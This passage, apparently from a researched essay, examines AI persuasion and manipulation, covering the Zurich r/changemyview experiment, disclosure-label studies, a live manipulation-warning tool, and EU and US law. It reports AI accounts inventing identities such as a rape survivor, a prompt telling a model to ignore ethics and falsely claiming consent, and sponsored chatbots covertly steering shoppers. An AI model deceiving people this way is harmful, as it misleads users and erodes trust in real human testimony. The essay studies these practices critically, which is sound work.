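
El-Sayed and colleagues list "social conformity pressure" as a manipulative strategy, and one of their examples is a statement about what most other people do. This seems too broad, because a true figure is also useful evidence. The fund's "seven in ten" would be dishonest if the fund had made it up, counted only people who clicked through to the donation page, or counted chatbots that claimed to have given.

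An operator can use even an accurate figure to pressure people. The message "Seven in ten gave, and we will show everyone who didn't" adds a threat of embarrassment but no further information about the charity. An operator who wants to inform people can give them the number once, without pressing them further.

### True reasons chosen to mislead

A persuader can also mislead people by choosing which true things to mention. The book-selling chatbots did this when they gave rival titles flat but accurate descriptions. So did the model that promoted conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims. El-Sayed and colleagues call this cherry-picking. They class it as one of several ways to alter the setting in which people choose, and rank it below deception for risk of harm. That seems too lenient when people think the chatbot is an impartial adviser, because leaving out the decisive fact can mislead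 them as much as a lie.

All persuaders have to leave something out. Even a nutrition label may steer shoppers towards health and away from taste. An omission matters when the missing information would give the person a reason to decide differently. The fund should mention that its schools are about to close, but it needn't mention the colour of its exercise books.

Another worry is that the model starts with a conclusion, given in the persuasion prompt, and then produces reasons for it. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do if it persuades. Software that generates a dozen drafts and picks the one most likely to persuade comes close to this description, because it selects a good reason over a bad one only when the good one is more persuasive.

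The assistant instructed to sell *Norwegian Wood* to a fantasy reader is a clear example. It praised the customer's adventurous spirit, but if its instructions had favoured the other novel, it could have told the same customer to stick with fantasy.

Lawyers also argue for conclusions they didn't choose, and we don't usually call that manipulation. A jury knows whom each lawyer represents and hears the other side, while a shopper who believes the chatbot is comparing books impartially has neither protection.

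### The experiment on r/changemyview

The Reddit experiment mentioned earlier, which caused a scandal in 2025, had many of these problems. The forum, r/changemyview, has almost four million users. People post a view there and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used more than 30 accounts to post replies written by language models, without telling anyone.

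The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three approaches:

- The models saw only the post.
- The models also received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- A model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the style of the forum.

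In every case, the software generated 16 replies, had a model judge them in a knockout tournament and posted the winner.

In the prompt for guessing people's characteristics, the researchers told the model not to worry about ethics and falsely stated that those people had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

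The accounts invented personal histories to suit the discussion. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release:

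| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Cited outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Claimed personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claimed an identity, such as a profession or ethnicity | 42.9% |
| Appealed to what a wider group believes or expects | 15.5% |

The accounts relied mainly on reasons and invented examples, and much less on social proof. The personal experience figure is less certain than the identity figure, because Jaidka and Ahmed checked a sample of the identity labels by hand but relied on earlier work to validate the experience labels. In one comment, the supposed author worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. The account used these imaginary people as evidence about how well real voters understand politics.

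The AI replies earned deltas 18% of the time with guesses about the poster, 17% without them and 9% when written in the forum's own style, compared with 3% for human replies. The profiling, perhaps the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference. The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human and AI replies. They also left out more than half of the 1,061 posts because someone had later deleted them. They didn't randomly vary whether a reply contained an invented life story, so the experiment can't show whether the lies made the replies more persuasive.

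### How the forum, the university and the researchers responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said that the subject was important enough to justify it. They argued that telling people would have made the study unfeasible, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They also pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views.

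The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who contact them first. They noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, which involved no unwitting participants. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they said their users "deserve a space free from this type of intrusion". They complained to the university and asked it to stop the researchers from publishing.

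The university first said that the project offered important insights and that the risks were minimal, although it had given the principal investigator a formal warning. It later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. In their summary, the researchers say only that the committee approved the study.

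According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left before the study began. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish and issued a "full and deeply felt apology".

The university said the risks were minimal, but it seems to have considered only the people who read the comments. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The researchers reported that no user had ever said they suspected AI. If nobody can tell which accounts are fake, everyone comes under suspicion, including a real rape survivor who describes what happened.

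### The case for persuasive agents

Persuasive agents can do good. In the earlier experiments, they weakened belief in conspiracy theories, reduced vaccine refusals and raised money for children. Simon suggests that such systems could also help people stop smoking. The journal *Science* has attached a notice to the main paper on conspiracy theories because the published analysis didn't fully match the paper's description of it. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that a reanalysis gave matching results and that the journal is evaluating it.

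People often want this kind of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues mention demand for persuasive techniques in coaching and weight management. A smoker who asks a chatbot to talk them out of the next cigarette has chosen both the goal and the persuader. Without such systems, people would still be exposed to tobacco advertising, conspiracy videos and other attempts to persuade them.

This last point has limits, because the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify every kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defence of nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people one way. Defenders say that some influence is unavoidable because every choice has to be presented somehow. But passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, and that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the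 door.

Consent is the most obvious difference between the smoker and the users of r/changemyview. Those users had asked people to argue with them, which is the researchers' best defence. But they had asked on a forum that banned AI comments, and they hadn't agreed to profiling, false testimony or taking part in research. The fund's survey-takers haven't asked for persuasion. They can still refuse, but they need to know who is asking and why.

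It also matters whose goal the agent serves. The smoker's chatbot serves the smoker, while a sponsored shopping chatbot serves the sponsor. A charity's chatbot is harder to classify because it serves third parties who may need the money far more than the donor does. Human fundraisers do the same, and we accept them as long as they are open about whom they serve.

Scale makes dishonesty worse. A lying canvasser reaches a few people a day, but an agent with a dishonest prompt can repeat the same lie in thousands of conversations at once, more than anyone could review. Scale can also help an honest charity, because one prompt is easier to inspect than the habits of a hundred canvassers.

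Cheap persuasion might also help small organisations that could never afford canvassers. But richer ones can still buy more conversations and better models, so the gap between them may not shrink. The encyclopedia suggests that financial, social or emotional desperation may make people especially vulnerable to pressure. If people who can't afford a subscription use chatbots paid for by sponsors, the poorest users could face the most persuasion on the sponsors' behalf.

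### Whether a good result excuses a covert method

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action, but something more important can outweigh it. If so, a persuader should use an honest method whenever one would work.

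A chatbot may sometimes be less persuasive if it is honest about being an AI. The evidence on human and AI labels is mixed, but in the COVID-19 experiment the model seemed more persuasive when it posed as a person. If that is right, a health agency would have to decide whether the extra persuasion justified lying to everyone, including the people an honest chatbot would have convinced. It would also have to consider how finding out about the lie would affect people's trust in real nurses.

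The Zurich researchers had a weaker excuse, because the eight-week experiment on basic income has since tested hidden persuasion on recruited, paid participants. Swissinfo cites two psychologists, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who accept that misinformation researchers sometimes have to hide the exact purpose of a study, but say that participants should know they are in one and agree to the use of their data. People who know this may behave less naturally, so the Zurich researchers were right that asking for consent has a drawback. But Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, says that "bad science is bad ethics," and the study they ran without consent had no proper human comparison.

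Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. The usual answer is that it undermines autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives. Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulation is a normal and often harmless part of life, as in courtship. One reply is that false information makes people worse at getting what they want. For example, someone who wants to follow the example of real donors fails if the donor they copy never existed.

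Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses a person's own reasoning as a tool, even when the aim is to help that person. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. If Gibert is right, we could object to the lies and the profiling in the Zurich case without first deciding what manipulation is.

### Choices that people stand by

People who are happy with a choice afterwards may still have been manipulated, but using their satisfaction as the test at least lets them judge for themselves. The writer Sarah Skwire suspects that some critics of advertising call consumers manipulated mainly because the critics consider their purchases irrational.

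But people may be happy with a choice only because they still believe the lie that led to it. A donor who admires the imaginary Daniel will probably feel good about following his example. Regret doesn't prove much either, since people regret plenty of choices that nobody influenced.

A better test would be to tell people everything and let them easily choose again. The book experiment did roughly this, and about one in eight of the persuaded shoppers who had kept their book then gave it up. The rest may have liked the book, or not cared enough to switch. Even full disclosure may not remove all of the influence, because stories about the wrong company still affected people slightly after they learned of the mistake.

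This test also can't show that the method was acceptable. Someone on r/changemyview might learn that the shelter worker never existed and keep the new opinion because the comment's other arguments were good, but could still reasonably object to the lie. The researchers counted deltas that people awarded before learning about the experiment, and reported no follow-up in their summary on how many would have awarded them again.

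## Disclosure, warnings and legal limits

Telling people afterwards that a chatbot was steering them helps only if they can still undo what they did. Most rules therefore require disclosure before or during the conversation. An operator could disclose any of three facts:

- Identity: "You are talking to an AI."
- Intent: "The Village Schools Fund has instructed this chatbot to persuade you to donate."
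- Payment: "The maker of this product pays us to recommend it."

Laws mostly require the identity disclosure, and in experiments it has done the least to reduce persuasion.

### Labels that identify an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance, and messages labeled as AI-written were no less persuasive than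 unlabeled ones.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live conversations. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that used the information prompt from the earlier British study. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout. The experiment was large enough to rule out a labeling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

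Almost everyone in this experiment knew they were talking to an AI, with or without the label, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label gave them little new information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the label in the American experiment also made no clear difference, even though most readers there learned something new from it. Only 31% of the unlabelled readers in that experiment thought an AI had written their message.

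The type of argument may matter more. Both experiments used evidence, but Gallegos and colleagues expect AI labels to weaken messages that sound more personal and human. Neither experiment tested first-person stories, the obvious example.

### Disclosing intent and payment

A third group in the British experiment saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. People argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties against it.

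This contrasts with the conspiracy experiments, where a warning about the AI's aim had no clear effect. But only the British disclosure revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its purpose. People may have reacted more to the concealment than to the attempt to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that they tested the disclosure as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of its parts. An extra group told about the chatbot's aim but not the instruction to hide it would help separate them.

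A smaller effect isn't necessarily a better outcome. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, so it can't show whether people rejected the bad arguments and kept the good ones, or just discounted everything. Some participants may have reported less change because they didn't want to look gullible after reading the instructions. The disclosure could also become less effective as people get used to it.

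The backlash against the campaign gives operators a reason not to disclose their intent voluntarily. Operators could also describe their intent misleadingly, for instance as "helping you explore the issue". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Disclosing payment has worked less well so far. The "Sponsored" labels and advance warning in the book experiment had no clear effect on what people chose. Unlike the British disclosure, they didn't show people the chatbot's instructions. Shoppers may also have had less reason to resist than voters who distrust a policy and have an opinion to defend.

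### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

People can't tell from a disclosure at the start of a chat which of the chatbot's later messages to be suspicious of. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that reads the conversation as it happens. A separate model checks each of the chatbot's messages for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favouring a brand and pretending to have human experiences. When it finds one, an animated dog alerts the user.

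The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of about 30. Everyone planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them at set points. One group had no help. Two groups learned about the tactics beforehand (prebunking), and two received warnings when the tactics appeared. Within each pair, one group only had to read the prompts and the other had to respond to them.

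Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%, and were the only intervention that clearly worked. When people had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which didn't clearly differ from the results with no help or with simple warnings. Prebunking had no clear effect.

Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and such reports were rare even in the group that resisted manipulation best. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate things. This fits the experiment with the two Murakami novels, in which the assistant still influenced customers who had noticed it was steering them.

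The groups were small, so the 18-point reduction is uncertain, and it applies only to manipulative recommendations. A warning would be less useful if it made people distrust good advice just as much, and people would soon ignore a tool that often raised false alarms. Still, someone could install such a tool without waiting for the chatbot's operator to admit anything.

### The European Union's AI Act

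Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Amendments that took effect on 27 July delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems but did not change this date, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A related duty to mark AI-generated content included a grace period for generative systems already on the market, which ended on 2 December, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

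Article 50 thus requires the disclosure that made no difference in the British experiment. The requirement may still be worth having, since people have reasons to want to know what they are talking to even if knowing doesn't change their opinions. But a chatbot can comply without revealing its purpose.

Article 5 goes further and bans some manipulation outright. It has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that all four of these conditions must hold:

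1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or do so in practice. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

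A system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data can break the law even if nobody intended the manipulation and the system has no intentions of its own. An occasional invented fact usually doesn't count as manipulation, as long as the company has warned users about such errors and taken precautions against them.

The fourth condition, significant harm, excludes most of the persuasion in these experiments. Using a made-up donor to persuade people to give fifty cents, for example, would almost certainly fall outside the ban. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary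 and the health benefits outweigh it. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, Article 5 applies only where process harm leads to a serious outcome harm.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, although the general ban on manipulation could protect lonely people. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

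For shops, the EU's older consumer law is often stricter. It prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and it doesn't require significant harm. The European Commission notes that, under a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. That could apply to the book-selling chatbots' flat descriptions of rival titles.

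### American rules on testimonials and bots

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) directly covers invented examples in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took full effect in October 2024. The rule bans businesses from creating or selling testimonials that misrepresent whether the customer exists, whether that customer used the product, or what the experience was like. The ban includes AI-generated fake reviews, according to NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024).

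The rule attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) defines a consumer testimonial as a promotional message that people are likely to believe reflects a real customer's opinions or experience. A sales chatbot that says "I've used this blender every morning for a year" would seem to fit if customers think it is a person. The case is weaker if they know it is a program, because they may not believe the claim reflects anyone's experience. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $53,088, so repeating one fake testimonial to thousands of customers could become very expensive.

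The rule also specifies how businesses must make required disclosures, such as that a testimonial comes from an employee. In an interactive medium, the disclosure must be unavoidable, so putting it behind a link or an icon isn't enough.

The FTC's older Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, cover payment more broadly. Under them, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and the advertiser must disclose any connection to the endorser, such as a payment, that people wouldn't expect and that would affect how they judge the endorsement. The Guides explain how the FTC interprets the general federal ban on deceptive business practices, and carry no penalties of their own.

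State laws on chatbots deal mainly with identity. California's law has been in force since July 2019. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. A charity's request for a donation involves neither a sale nor a vote, so a chatbot like Jessie could probably use a human name in California without breaking this law.

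Maine passed a law in 2025 that requires a business to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, whatever the operator's intentions. Utah changed its law the same year so that most businesses need to disclose only when a customer clearly asks, though some licensed professions have stricter duties. None of these three laws requires a chatbot to reveal its instructions.

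### What developers promise

Companies that run chatbots also set their own limits. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. In *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its announcement, OpenAI promises that adverts won't influence ChatGPT's answers and will appear separately with a "sponsored" label. OpenAI uses the topics of conversations to choose adverts, but advertisers can't see the conversations. It doesn't show adverts to users it believes are under 18, or near subjects such as health and politics.

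This separation would prevent the kind of persuasion in the book experiment, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps the promise. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected measures of consumer trust. Such measures would probably miss hidden steering. Salvi and colleagues found that shoppers were more satisfied with every chatbot in the study, including the one that secretly promoted books, than with the search page.

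Developers also restrict what their customers may do. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. These rules can stop a campaign from using OpenAI's models openly, but an operator could switch to a model with downloadable weights, whose developer can't cut off access.

The largest developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they handle the most severe risks. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks, but in April 2025 it removed the category and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change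 beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale, so it wouldn't affect an ordinary sales chatbot.

### "Most customers like you chose this"

Suppose an online shop's chatbot recommends a coffee machine that costs €180 in Europe and $180 in the United States. It says, "Most customers like you chose this." Only 40% of similar customers did, and the manufacturer pays the shop to promote the machine. The table shows what each set of rules would probably require.

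| Rule | What the shop would have to do |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Make sure customers know the chatbot is an AI, unless it is obvious |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Nothing, because overpaying for a coffee machine is unlikely to be significant harm |
| EU consumer law | Correct the figure and disclose the payment |
| FTC rule on reviews and testimonials | Probably nothing, because the chatbot cites no particular customer |
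| FTC's general ban on deception | Correct the figure, and disclose the payment if customers wouldn't expect it |
| California's bot law | Avoid posing as a human to deceive customers into buying |
| OpenAI's advertising promises, if ChatGPT made the recommendation | Keep the payment from influencing the answer, and show any advert separately |

The American rules treat invented examples and invented social proof differently. If the chatbot said "Maria has a small kitchen like yours and loves hers", and Maria didn't exist, the shop would risk a penalty for each violation. A false statement about most customers is also illegal and could mislead people at least as much, but it doesn't fit the definition of a testimonial very well. It also isn't one of the "fake indicators of social media influence" that the rule bans, such as bought followers. The FTC would probably have to rely on the general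 ban on deceptive practices, under which it usually can't fine a company for a first offence.

Even a true figure could mislead. The shop could define "like you" so narrowly that only five customers qualify, three of whom bought the machine. It could also try several definitions and keep whichever produced a majority. If the chatbot has been recommending the machine to everyone for months, the majority may exist only because of those recommendations, so the shop should count only customers who chose without them.

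An honest version might read: "I'm the shop's AI assistant. Last year, before I started making recommendations, 1,900 people bought a coffee machine here, and 40% of them chose this one, more than any other model. Its maker pays us to promote it." To disclose its intent as well, the shop would have to add that it has told the chatbot to sell this machine, though none of the rules in the table clearly requires this disclosure.
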